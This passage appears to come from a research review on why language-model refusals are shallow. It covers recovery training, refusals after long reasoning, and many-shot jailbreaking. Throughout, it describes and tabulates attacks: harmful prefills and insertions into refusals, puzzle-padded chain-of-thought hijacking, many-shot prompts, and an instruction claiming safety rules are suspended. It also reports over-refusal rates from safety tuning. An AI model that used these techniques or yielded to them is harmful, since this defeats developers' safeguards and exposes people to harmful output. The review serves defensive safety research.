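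Young's proposed remedy resembles recovery examples. It starts the model from harmful text and penalizes it for not producing a recovery token such as "Sorry". Beyond the harm horizon, a penalty of strength μ raises the log-odds of recovery at position t by μγᵗ⁻¹, where γ sets how quickly the penalty fades with depth. If the base model would recover 1% of the time and μ is 5, a penalty that doesn't fade (γ = 1) raises this to 60%. If the penalty fades by 1% per token (γ = 0.99), recovery at token 100 reaches only 6%.

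### Replies that continue as they began

SFT provides most of the safety training in the open recipes, and it has a gradient at every token. Lyu and colleagues argue that this gradient also shrinks at later tokens. They call a base model's tendency to continue whatever reply has begun "autoregressive consistency". Formally, they assume that for any ε > 0, there is a position after which the model gives each next token of the example a probability above 1 − ε.

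SFT raises the score of the correct next token by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. A token at 99% therefore gets only a hundredth of the largest possible push. Lyu and colleagues prove that the whole gradient from a late token is at most

C√(2ε) / (1 − ε),

where C limits how strongly the weights can affect the scores. The same bound applies to late tokens in both replies of a DPO pair. An induction over training steps then shows that late predictions stay confident and late gradients stay small.

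The induction requires a small learning rate, which must be smaller still when training takes more steps. In effect, this caps how far the weights can move in total, at a level chosen so that predictions of later tokens cannot change much. Like Young's result on divergence, the theorem describes modest training runs better than extensive ones.

The confidence assumption is a bigger problem. When Lyu and colleagues measured the probability of the next token in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, it rose sharply after the first few positions but then leveled off near 0.5. They reply that 0.5 is high for ordinary prose, where many wordings would do, and call the result a "soft" version of the assumption. But with ε = 0.5 the bound is 2C, and the gradient from a single token can never exceed about 1.4C anyway, so the theorem adds no limit at the measured probabilities. Training still pushes on the score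 of a token at 0.5 half as hard as it possibly could, and a reply has far more late tokens than early ones. But late in a refusal, these pushes mostly teach the model how to continue refusing.

Direct measurements have found larger gradients early in a reply, but not yet in safety training. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on two harmless datasets, one of database queries and one of summaries, and found much larger gradients on the first few tokens. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) compared gradients across kinds of training reply instead of token positions. A stock refusal and an arbitrary fixed string produced similarly large gradients. Natural replies written for each prompt produced much smaller ones, in a nearly unrelated direction. This suggests that gradient size depends more on how unexpected the wording is than on whether the reply is a refusal.

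Repetition may also matter. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) shows that when many refusals start with the same token, their gradients at that token share a direction and reinforce one another. Later tokens vary more between refusals, so their gradients should reinforce one another less. Nearly all of Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals start with "I", so this effect could concentrate training on the opening even if the model were never close to certain about what follows.

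### Harmful text inserted into a refusal

If models continue whatever text has been started, harmful text inserted anywhere in a reply should lead to more harmful text, even after a long refusal. Lyu and colleagues tested this by cutting a refusal off at a random point, adding the first tokens of a harmful answer, and letting the model continue. They counted an attack as successful if the next 50 tokens contained no phrase from a list of refusals, so vague or useless text also counted.

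Three versions of Llama-2-7b-Chat were trained on the same 256 harmful requests, mixed equally with harmless ones. The first learned from ordinary refusals. The second learned from replies that opened with 50 harmful tokens and then refused. The third learned from refusals with 50 harmful tokens inserted at whichever of 32 random points made the model most favor continuing the harm. The table gives attack success rates on HEx-PHI, averaged over three runs.

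| Harmful text | Ordinary refusals | Recovery at the opening | Recovery across positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the opening, 25 tokens | 75.3% | 3.8% | 6.5% |
| At the opening, 50 tokens | 80.4% | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| At the opening, 75 tokens | 81.6% | 13.2% | 13.5% |
| At the opening, 100 tokens | 84.3% | 20.9% | 21.2% |
| Within a refusal, 25 tokens | 76.6% | 18.4% | 2.7% |
| Within a refusal, 50 tokens | 80.4% | 22.3% | 3.4% |
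| Within a refusal, 75 tokens | 83.6% | 27.6% | 4.8% |
| Within a refusal, 100 tokens | 85.8% | 34.3% | 5.9% |

These models can clearly be made to abandon a refusal they have started. With ordinary training, 25 harmful tokens worked about as well in the middle of a refusal as at the start of a reply. Training on harmful openings removed most of this weakness, cutting attack success from 76.6% to 18.4%, but the model remained much safer at the position it had trained on. Training across positions closed the gap with little loss of safety at the opening, at least in Llama 2. The loss was larger in Gemma 2 9B, where attacks with 25 harmful tokens at the opening succeeded 13.8% of the time after training across positions and 7.1% after training on openings.

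This supports the view that recovery depends partly on training at nearby positions. However, only the training across positions included a search for the most dangerous insertion point, so some of its advantage may come from harder examples. The broader tests don't separate these causes either. Training across positions cut a suffix attack's success rate from 34.5% to 2.5%, but that was relative to the original model, not the version trained on openings.

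The experiment also changes how to read the harm horizon. When a model writes a reply unaided, "I cannot" may settle whether the reply will be harmful. But inserted text can turn the reply toward harm at any point, and a model that has only continued its own refusals has had no practice in returning to a refusal.

### How early preference data separates good from bad

A harm horizon depends on what scores the replies. In RLHF, a preference model (also called a reward model) usually does the scoring, and Young notes that it may have its own harm horizon. If its score depends mainly on the opening, later tokens get little training signal even when the real harm comes late.

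In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), who are not the group behind the recovery examples, looked for this in preference data. They cut both replies in every pair to their first 50%, 40%, 33% or 25% and trained reward models on the shortened replies. They then tested the models on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two replies the higher score. Guessing would be right half the time. The table shows accuracy on the safety questions.

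| Preference data | Full replies | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 82.2% | 80.7% | 79.5% | 81.6% | 80.3% |
| UltraFeedback | 74.2% | 76.3% | 78.5% | 73.8% | 67.6% |
| RLHFlow | 67.3% | 66.2% | 64.4% | 59.9% | 60.8% |
| SHP | 79.1% | 80.5% | 78.3% | 77.0% | 75.9% |

Dropping the second half of every reply changed accuracy by at most about two points and raised it in two datasets. People wrote the replies in SHP, so the pattern does not come only from models writing from left to right.

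These results show that the beginning of a reply is usually enough to tell which reply is better. They don't show that the end contains less information, because the experiments only removed the ends of replies. If a good reply is good throughout, a reward model might judge replies just as well from their second halves. Also, a quarter of a long reply can be a hundred tokens or more, which extends well past a refusal's usual "I cannot".

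The same team's DPO results suggest that later text matters for general quality. Training Llama 3.1 8B on full replies raised its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 21.5% to 24.9%, and training on only the first half of each reply did equally well. Training on only the first quarter gave a win rate of 21.1%, no better than before training.

They also compared a DPO-trained model with its starting point on 1,000 instructions from general-purpose datasets. The KL divergence was again highest in the early tokens. This pattern is therefore not limited to refusals, and an explanation based on harm alone is probably incomplete. Young's mathematics would still hold if any other score, such as helpfulness, replaced the harm score.

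### The "incomplete learning" account

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, argue that the structure of next-token training causes the first tokens to change most. They say that late tokens have diluted gradients because they depend on longer contexts, and that early tokens gain extra gradient because they influence every token after them.

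Neither argument is convincing. The error at token 100 passes back through the same number of network layers as the error at token 1. The error at a late token does send gradient back through the model's processing of earlier tokens, but that gradient improves the prediction of the late token. Bach and colleagues define a measure of gradient size by position, but the evidence they report is about the finished models' predictions, not gradients.

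Their main evidence is a count of "base-favored tokens", which are tokens that the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does. They interpret these as places where safety training is unfinished. After harmful openings, the count fell from about 45 in the first positions to about 35 after 15 tokens. But if two models differ at all, each must give some tokens a higher probability than the other does, because probabilities add up to one. The most frequent base-favored tokens were an end-of-turn marker, brackets and line breaks, so the count doesn't distinguish unfinished safety training from a difference in formatting.

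The paper's interventions are more informative. One lowers the score of each token that the base model prefers more than the aligned model does, in proportion to the difference. This exaggerates what alignment changed at every position. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it cut the success rate of four-token prefills from 47.5% to 0.2%, with little change on most tests of ability. Exaggerating the change should not have helped if alignment had changed nothing relevant to safety after a harmful opening, so ordinary training appears to leave a push toward safety there that is too weak to change the reply by itself. This counts against Young's prediction about recovery, though four tokens may fall short of the harm horizon.

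Bach and colleagues also trained models to suppress tokens that the base model favors in harmful answers. The success rate of prefill attacks fell from 96.1% to 16.4% in Qwen3-8B and from 85.9% to 44.3% in Qwen2.5-7B. In Llama-2-7B-Chat it fell to 0.5%, about the same as the 0.8% they measured for recovery examples.

### Where the decision falls

These objections don't affect Young's covariance formula, which doesn't assume small changes or separate parameters and holds at any stage of training. In reinforcement learning, a position gets useful signal only if the model reaches it and the possible next tokens differ in how much harm they lead to. For SFT, it is still true that examples without a harmful start don't show the model how to turn back from one, however large their gradients are.

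If training pressure follows the decision about harm, then moving that decision to another part of the output should also move where training has its effect. The models of Ma and colleagues write an assessment of the user's intent, then a decision to comply or refuse, then the reply. In one version, the reward depends only on whether the decision is right and the reply isn't empty. The decision therefore determines almost all of the reward, and the formula predicts very little signal in the reply itself. Ma and colleagues did find that training mainly affected the short deliberation before the reply. The average share of safe replies from Llama 3.1 8B still rose from 66.3% to 90.4% across five tests. But the deliberation also comes first in the output, so these results don't show whether training affected it most because it contains the decision or because it comes first.

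Researchers can use diffusion language models to separate the order in which tokens are written from their position in the text. These models start with a reply made entirely of blanks and fill them in over many rounds, not necessarily from left to right. In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) fixed a phrase of agreement at different places in a blank 128-token reply to a harmful request, then let two safety-trained diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, fill in the rest. The table gives the share of replies that were unsafe.

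| Place of the phrase | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| No phrase | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| At the start | 93.9% | 74.1% |
| An eighth of the way in | 71.9% | 31.6% |
| A quarter of the way in | 51.1% | 20.5% |
| Halfway | 38.3% | 5.1% |
| Three quarters of the way in | 29.7% | 5.1% |

The phrase was in place before the model wrote anything, so the order of writing cannot explain the differences between the rows. Position clearly matters, especially in Dream. But LLaDA still gave unsafe replies 38.3% of the time when the phrase was in the middle, so text that is fixed early can influence a reply without being at the start of it. Some of the decline down the table may occur simply because a phrase placed three quarters of the way through leaves only about 30 tokens for the instructions it introduces.

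## Refusal after long reasoning

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning, often thousands of tokens long, then a special marker and its answer, so any refusal in the answer comes late in the output. If coming late were enough to weaken refusal, the same model would refuse the same request less often after longer reasoning. Models whose safety training covered the reasoning should keep refusing however long they reason if the cause is instead a lack of such training.

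The marker complicates the first prediction. It opens the answer much as the assistant header opens an ordinary reply, so the model may get another chance to refuse at that point, no matter how much it has already written.

### The refusal cliff

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, tracked a refusal signal through the reasoning of open models. They trained a linear probe on each model's last-layer activations at the final token before the answer. The 256 training examples were refusals of harmful AdvBench requests and answers to harmless requests from a chat dataset. The probe distinguished refusals from answers with over 95% accuracy on held-out examples. They then applied the probe at every token of the reasoning and called its output the refusal score.

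The models tested included QwQ, Skywork-OR1 and several models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, that is, trained to imitate its reasoning. In the models that often complied with harmful requests, the refusal score rose during the reasoning and leveled off about as high as in well-aligned models. It then dropped abruptly over the last few tokens, which include the end-of-reasoning marker. Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, which refused more reliably, showed little or no such drop. If refusal weakened with distance, the score should have declined gradually.

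To find the cause, Yin and colleagues measured how much each attention head (a component that carries information from earlier tokens to the current one) raised or lowered the score at the cliff. A few heads lowered it strongly. Switching off the 3% that lowered it most brought the attack success rate below 10% on JailbreakBench, a set of plainly harmful requests, and on WildJailbreak, whose requests are disguised. They did not switch off more heads when generating text, because that can make the output collapse.

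They also used the cliff to choose training data. From about 40,000 WildJailbreak training examples, they picked the 700 (1.7%) with the largest drop in score and fine-tuned two distilled models on them. The table gives attack success rates.

| Training examples | JailbreakBench, Llama 8B | JailbreakBench, Qwen 7B | WildJailbreak, Llama 8B | WildJailbreak, Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 31.2% | 19.0% | 38.0% |
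| All 40,000 | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 5,616 chosen by a language model | 4.0% | 1.5% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| 700 with the largest cliffs | 5.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

Yin and colleagues call the results in the last row comparable to those of full training, although WildJailbreak attacks still succeeded three to six times as often. They also didn't compare the selected examples with 700 random ones, so it's unclear how much the selection contributed. But if a model needs so little training to refuse after its reasoning, it probably already had most of what it needed to do so.

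The probe may have been detecting the model's recognition of harm rather than an intention to refuse. In its training data, every refusal followed a harmful request and every ordinary answer followed a harmless one, so it could have succeeded by detecting harmful topics. If it did, the high scores during the reasoning match the earlier finding that models far into a harmful reply still register the harm. The drop at the marker is harder to dismiss, because switching off the attention heads behind it changed what the models wrote.

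### How early the outcome is settled

A probe that compares refusals with compliance on the same kind of request avoids this problem. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, built one for four open models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. It used the activations at the first token of the reasoning to predict whether the model would eventually refuse. Its balanced accuracy was 76% to 88%, where guessing gives 50%. The identity of that first token predicted almost nothing.

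The researchers then cut reasoning passages off at various points and had the model write eight answers from each. After the first 20% of the reasoning, the eight answers usually agreed on whether to refuse. Forcing the models to reason past their natural stopping point did not change this pattern. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) found in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that small differences in the opening sentence of a distilled model's reasoning can completely determine whether it refuses.

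So for many requests the later reasoning has little effect, and a refusal that comes thousands of tokens into the output may have been almost entirely decided near the start. This resembles the pattern in ordinary replies, except that the opening of the reasoning matters most, rather than the opening of the answer.

Whether a model reasons at all does affect whether it refuses. Ri and colleagues compared each model with its reasoning switched on and off, and the majority outcome changed for 3% to 30% of prompts. Reasoning shifted three of the models toward compliance, on both harmful and harmless requests, and shifted GPT-OSS-20B toward refusal. Because the direction varies between models, a general effect of distance is less likely.

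### Longer reasoning in both directions

Experiments disagree about how longer reasoning affects refusal, partly because they lengthen the reasoning in different ways. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested s1-32B on 100 harmful requests, with its reasoning cut to a short placeholder, left alone or lengthened by a prompt. It also tested an attack on GPT-5-mini at several reasoning-effort settings. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) fixed the reasoning of 12 open models at lengths from 100 to 16,000 tokens. The researchers inserted the end-of-reasoning marker when a model reached the limit and the word "Wait" when it tried to stop early.

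In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) varied how much reasoning they requested from o1-preview and o1-mini. In one test, 40 people tried to make o1-preview break its content rules without knowing which reasoning level it was using. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) varied the effort setting of the gpt-oss models on tasks where the text implied a harmful aim but never stated it. Higher numbers in the table mean safer behavior.

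| Study | Model | Measure | Least reasoning | Most reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | s1-32B | Harmful requests without compliance | 73% | 20% |
| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | Failed attacks | 28% | 32% |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Refused harmful requests | about 70% | about 70% |
| Wu and colleagues | QwQ-32B | Ignored injected instructions | about 35% | about 75% |
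| Zaremba and colleagues | o1-preview | Attempts per successful human attack | 11.0 | 22.6 |
| Fu and colleagues | GPT-oss-120b | Unfulfilled harmful aims, 64,000-token context | 12% | 63% |

Wu and colleagues controlled reasoning length best, and they found almost no effect on plain harmful requests. Differences between conditions may explain some of the fall from 73% to 20% in the s1-32B result, which seems to contradict theirs. The shortest s1-32B condition had almost no reasoning, and the longest used a different prompt. Yin and colleagues also saw more refusals when they cut reasoning short, and the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar finding from other researchers. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, even the shortest budget left room for the opening sentence that can settle the outcome, which may be why further tokens changed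 so little.

Those further tokens were mostly about the request. Zhao and colleagues instead had models reason through a harmless puzzle before reaching a harmful request. Their attack succeeded at least 94% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini, Grok 3 Mini and Claude 4 Sonnet. But an automated search had also revised the prompts to get the models to comply, so these success rates don't isolate the effect of length.

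In a separate experiment on Qwen3-14B, Zhao and colleagues kept the puzzle prompt fixed, cut the puzzle reasoning at six lengths from 1,000 to 47,000 tokens, and measured activity along a "refusal direction" in the model's activations. This refusal signal weakened with longer reasoning for harmful requests but hardly changed for harmless ones. In a shorter range of lengths, the model's attention also shifted from the harmful request toward the puzzle. Removing the signal raised the attack success rate on plain harmful requests from 11% to 91%, so it does affect behavior. But the length experiment didn't measure replies, so it doesn't establish how much the refusal rate falls per thousand tokens.

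This is the best evidence that distance can weaken refusal, although the added tokens also changed the subject. *RAPO* (2026) makes the related argument that models are most likely to comply when the prompt is complex and the reasoning is long but little of that reasoning assesses safety. If so, a long passage that keeps returning to the request should weaken refusal less than an equally long puzzle.

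More reasoning helped most when the model had a clear rule to apply. In some of Zaremba and colleagues' tests, the prompt told o1 to ignore everything between two tags, and an attacker controlled the text inside them. Attack success fell toward zero as reasoning increased. Wu and colleagues' prompts for the injection test also stated the rule. For ordinary misuse requests, Zaremba and colleagues found that more reasoning helped little against an automated attacker that could rephrase a request until answering it no longer clearly broke a policy.

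The averages in their data can mislead, because at every requested level of reasoning except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in cases with a typical amount. Some of these long passages were unproductive loops. Harder attacks might cause both the long reasoning and the failures, so the comparison doesn't show that length caused the failures. Still, asking a model to think harder is evidently different from using an attack to prolong its reasoning.

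The gpt-oss results suggest that extra reasoning can also help a model recognize a harmful aim. When Fu and colleagues classified the smaller model's outputs at 16,000 tokens of context, the share in which it failed to recognize the harmful aim fell from 72.7% at low effort to 13.0% at high effort. The model had to work out what the text implied before it could refuse. A plainly harmful request doesn't require that step, which would fit the flat results for Qwen3-8B. But an effort setting can change how a model reasons as well as how long, so this experiment controls length less strictly than a forced budget does.

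### Safety training that covers the reasoning

OpenAI's deliberative alignment includes reasoning in its safety training examples. According to *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), a reasoning model receives a request with the relevant safety policies and writes its reasoning and an answer. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches a model to produce that reasoning and answer for the request. The training therefore applies directly to the whole of the reasoning, including the point where the answer begins.

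Zaremba and colleagues relied on what o1 had learned about OpenAI's policies in safety training, but they did not compare o1 with a version that lacked this training. Their results therefore cannot separate the effect of more reasoning from that of training the model to reason about safety. They do show that the benefit extends beyond known attacks, because the team did no training against the attacks it tested.

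*STAR-1* (2025) applies the deliberative approach to open models with only about 1,000 examples. Fu and colleagues tested two safety-tuned versions of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one trained with STAR-1 and one called SafePath. When the text stated the harmful request outright, both versions had a safe rate of 100%, up from 72% for the original model. When the model had to infer the aim, the safe rate rose from 34% to 55% with STAR-1 and 82% with SafePath. But the STAR-1 version also refused 36.4% of harmless requests and SafePath refused 41.2%, up from 1.6%. Ri and colleagues found the same side effect in most of the methods they examined. Some of the apparent gain may therefore come from the models refusing more requests of every kind.

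Wu and colleagues tested how reasoning length affects refusal in both R1 models and STAR-1 versions of them, which were further trained on safety reasoning. Both kinds of model refused plain harmful requests about as often after long reasoning as after short reasoning, so the further training was not necessary to prevent a decline. This is evidence against the simplest form of the sparse-supervision hypothesis, at least for requests whose harm is obvious from the start.

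Other methods train models to correct their reasoning before they answer. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) describes one that finds and corrects unsafe steps, on the grounds that models often recognize a risk and then find reasons to disregard it. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach this kind of correction. For some harmful requests, they started the model's reasoning with an unsafe passage from another model and rewarded the final answer only if it was safe. For some harmless requests, they started it with needlessly cautious reasoning and rewarded a helpful answer. They trained the model only on the tokens it wrote itself.

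This creates the variation in outcomes that Young's covariance formula requires, in situations the model might rarely reach on its own. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same 5,000 prompts, the method raised safety scores by an average of 12.3% on direct harmful requests and 21.0% on jailbreak prompts. The jailbreak gains appeared without planted reasoning at test time. Helpfulness also rose by 7.8% on harmless requests that models tend to refuse, so a general shift toward refusal cannot explain the result.

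Peng and colleagues changed what training covered, and safety improved considerably even though the two versions used similar numbers of tokens at test time. This is the strongest evidence in reasoning models that coverage matters independently of token count. But the planted passages always came at the start of the reasoning, so the experiment is weaker evidence about recovery thousands of tokens later.

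What a model's training covers may also determine whether longer reasoning helps. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) propose that extra reasoning improves robustness more when the training data resemble the parts of an attack. They tested this on models that read images, using pictures altered to mislead the models. One model gained little from extra reasoning until the researchers trained its image encoder to withstand such alterations, and then it gained significantly. This experiment tested only image recognition. A similar test of refusal would give long, off-topic reasoning to two copies of a model, only one of which had safety training that covered such reasoning, but none of these studies made that comparison.

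## Prompts filled with many examples of bad behavior

A model can also be far into its context before it starts a reply. In many-shot jailbreaking, one long prompt contains a made-up conversation in which an assistant answers many harmful requests. The prompt ends with the request the attacker wants answered, and the model often continues the pattern by answering it. Unlike in a real conversation, the model wrote none of the earlier replies. Shallow refusals alone cannot explain the failure, because the model is starting a new reply.

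Adding more examples of bad behavior to a prompt could weaken refusals for three reasons. The examples provide more evidence that the assistant in the text answers harmful requests. The added length could weaken refusals regardless of content. The prompt also becomes less like the short requests in most safety training, which is the cause according to the sparse-supervision hypothesis. Researchers have tried to separate these causes by changing the examples, by replacing them with harmless text of the same length, and by training models on long prompts.

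### The power law

In the classic study, *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues tested models that are now several generations old. They had a model without harmlessness training write hundreds of harmful question-and-answer pairs, shuffled these into a dialogue, and sent it to the target model as a single query. Anthropic's Claude 2.0 resisted five examples but consistently gave harmful replies after 256. On questions about malevolent personality traits, about 128 examples were enough to get harmful answers from all five models tested, including GPT-4.

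The researchers measured how improbable a model found a harmful reply after n examples, and the results followed a power law:

−E[log P(harmful reply | n examples)] = C n^(−α) + K.

The left side falls toward zero as the harmful reply becomes certain, but it can't fall below K, however many examples the prompt contains. If K is zero, C is the left side's value after one example, and the curve becomes a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The line's intercept is log C, and its steepness, α, shows how quickly further examples make the harmful reply more likely.

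The table below uses invented numbers to show why the difference matters. It gives the probability of one particular harmful reply when K is zero.

| Examples | Original model (C = 8, α = 0.5) | Higher intercept (C = 16, α = 0.5) | Flatter slope (C = 8, α = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.00001% | 0.03% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.03% | 0.09% |
| 16 | 13.5% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 36.8% | 13.5% | 0.5% |
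| 256 | 60.7% | 36.8% | 1.0% |

Doubling C makes the model look thousands of times safer after one example, but an attacker can cancel the gain by using four times as many examples. Flattening the slope has no effect after one example but makes the model much safer after 256.

Anil and colleagues tracked the intercept and slope during ordinary safety training. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning mainly raised the intercept and did not reduce the slope. A test with few examples would therefore have shown the model getting safer, even though each further example still weakened its safety as fast as before. A higher intercept may be enough to protect a model that accepts only short prompts. But combining the attack with another jailbreak can lower the intercept again, so the attack needs fewer examples.

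### What the examples teach

Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. Anil and colleagues found that it follows power laws on harmless tasks too, such as trivia and logic questions. The power laws had steeper slopes for larger models in the Claude 2.0 family, so these models learned faster from both good and bad examples. The attack probably relies on the same ability that makes long prompts useful, which would make the vulnerability hard to remove.

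The content of the examples mattered as well as their number. When the final request involved deception, examples only about discrimination did not get the model to comply. Varied examples from every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception itself. Prompt length alone cannot explain that difference. A varied set gives the model better evidence that the assistant will answer anything.

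Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, make this idea precise by treating the model as if it were working out which of several behaviors the prompt comes from. In the simplest case, with one safe and one harmful behavior, Bayes' theorem gives

odds of harmful behavior after n examples = prior odds × rⁿ,

where r is how many times likelier a typical example is under the harmful behavior than under the safe one. If the prior odds are one in a million and r is 2, the odds are even after 20 examples. Training that makes the prior odds a thousand times smaller adds only 10 examples to that. Training that lowers r to 1.1 would raise the number from 20 to about 145.

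Arora and colleagues fitted a law of this kind to Llama 3.1 8B before and after Meta's fine-tuning. They found that fine-tuning had reduced the prior probability of harmful behavior but not how readily the model learned it from examples. This agrees with the earlier result on intercepts and slopes, although the two laws have different shapes. Among small models trained on artificial data, larger ones needed more fine-tuning to stop examples from reviving an unwanted behavior.

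How a prompt presents the examples also matters. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) examined whether harmful answers in a prompt make a model misbehave on unrelated questions. In some models but not others, misbehavior rose when the prompt presented the answers as behavior to continue rather than as evidence to consult. A lot of harmful text is therefore not enough by itself, because the model also has to treat the text as a guide to its next reply.

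### Training on many-example prompts

Models may fail on these prompts because safety training never included them. Anil and colleagues tried including them, by training a model to give harmless replies to prompts with up to 10 examples, and then tested it on prompts with up to 30. The intercept rose again, but the slope hardly changed. Reinforcement learning on prompts of the same length gave the same result. Anthropic wrote in *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a shorter account of the work, that such fine-tuning "merely delayed the jailbreak".

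A later experiment found the opposite. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) reproduced the attack on Llama 3.1 8B, then fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 conversations. Some were attack prompts containing 8 to 49 harmful answers or 8 to 65 insults to the user. Each of these ended with a safe reply, and the model was trained only on that reply. Half of the attack prompts used imitation labels instead of the special tokens that mark who is speaking. The rest of the training data was ordinary conversations and number puzzles, included to protect the model's other abilities. The table gives the share of replies that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged inappropriate.

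| Test set | Original, no examples | Original, 4 examples | Original, 48 examples | Fine-tuned, 48 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, same source as training | 5% | 4% | 44% | 2% |
| Harmful requests, second source | 1% | 6% | 29% | 1% |
| Harmful requests, third source (28 examples, not 48) | 1% | 3% | 21% | 4% |
| Insults | 2% | 42% | 96% | 0% |

The slope also changed, from −0.013 to 0.001 on the insults test. A negative slope means that more examples make the bad reply more likely. The slope was also slightly positive on two of the three sets of harmful requests. On the third, which came from the same source as the training data, it remained at −0.011, and Ackerman and Panickssery estimated that the attack would begin to work there at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens.

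Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference between their results and those of Anil and colleagues to the imitation labels in their training data, but the range of prompt lengths used in training may matter at least as much. Anil and colleagues trained on up to 10 examples and tested on three times as many, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery never tested beyond the numbers they had trained on. Their tests also stopped at 8,192 tokens, though the model accepts 128,000. Both results would be expected if training on these prompts protects a model mainly near the lengths it covers, as recovery examples do within a reply.

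This is good evidence that missing training contributes to the failure, but it doesn't show which training was missing. Every attack prompt in the training set was both long and full of bad examples, so the model may have learned to disregard bad examples, to refuse at the end of a long context, or both. Training a second copy on refusals that follow long harmless text would help tell these apart.

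The fine-tuning did little damage to normal in-context learning. The model did as well as before on a task it could solve only by learning from the examples in the prompt, and it refused fewer harmless requests. Its average score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, went from 7.85 to 7.73, a difference within the margin of error. But the fine-tuned model did worse in long ordinary chats. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared pairs of replies to real users' conversations, it preferred the original model's 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 22%. GPT-4 Turbo's preferences were similar. The fine-tuned model explained less and used fewer lists. When the judges rated each reply separately, they found both models' replies equally appropriate.

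Meta had reported success with similar training a year earlier. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), fine-tuning models on safe replies that follow demonstrations of unsafe behavior effectively neutralized attacks with as many as 256 examples, with little or no increase in false refusals. Meta ran these tests internally, and the published results focus on its largest model, with 405 billion parameters. The claim is hard to reconcile with the 8B model's failures at 48 examples, or with the finding that that model's fine-tuning changed only the prior. The smaller model may have benefited less, or the training may not have carried over to other kinds of examples, such as insults.

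Anil and colleagues tested a defense that required no training. When they added warnings about jailbreaks before and after a prompt with 205 examples, the attack's success rate on deception requests fell from 61% to 2%. Putting examples of refusals in front of the prompt lowered it only to 54%. Claude 2.0 could evidently still refuse after 205 bad examples if the prompt included warnings. The assistant header that Zhang and colleagues inserted into harmful replies had a similar effect. In both cases, the model could still refuse, but the context no longer triggered refusals.

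### The same length with other text

If a prompt's length is the main cause of weaker safety behavior, harmless text should weaken it as much as harmful examples do. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) filled prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with different kinds of text and ended each with one of 50 clearly harmful requests. They used GPT-4o to judge the replies.

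The first test used harmful examples and an ordinary opening instruction to be helpful. Llama 3.1 70B complied with 4% of requests after 256 examples and 78% after 512, which nearly filled its context window (the most text it can take in at once). Qwen2.5-7B went from 10% to 92%. But the much larger Qwen2.5-72B reached only 4% at 512 examples, and Llama 3.1 8B stayed at 0%.

That zero seems to contradict the 44% that Ackerman and Panickssery measured in the same 8B model with far fewer examples. The format may explain the difference. Kim and colleagues labeled the speakers in plain text, and when Ackerman and Panickssery used imitation labels, the original 8B model gave almost no inappropriate answers to harmful requests. They suspect that such a small model has trouble reading unfamiliar labels. The requests and judges also differed, which can change the results greatly. In *Concerns in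 Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026), a keyword test counted 96.0% of attacks in less common languages as successful, while a language model that scored the same kind of attack counted 2.7%.

Kim and colleagues found that harmful replies from Llama 3.1 8B became steadily more probable as examples were added, but the attack still failed at most prompt lengths. The log-probability of a harmful reply can therefore follow a power law even when the model almost never gives one in practice.

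To compare kinds of text, the researchers opened each prompt with a hostile instruction claiming that the model's safety rules were suspended. With no filler text, this instruction succeeded about 3% of the time against Llama 3.1 70B and 10% against Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives success rates with filler added.

| Filler text | Llama 3.1 70B, 2,000 tokens | Llama 3.1 70B, 64,000 tokens | Llama 3.1 70B, 128,000 tokens | Qwen2.5-7B, 128,000 tokens |
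|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied harmful exchanges | 4.0% | 4.0% | 84.8% | 86.6% |
| One harmful exchange, repeated | 18.8% | 0.8% | 79.1% | 4.4% |
| Varied harmless exchanges | 89.5% | 0.0% | 33.1% | 70.8% |
| One harmless exchange, repeated | 52.0% | 21.2% | 84.5% | 8.4% |
| Essays | 20.7% | 17.3% | 14.7% | 67.6% |
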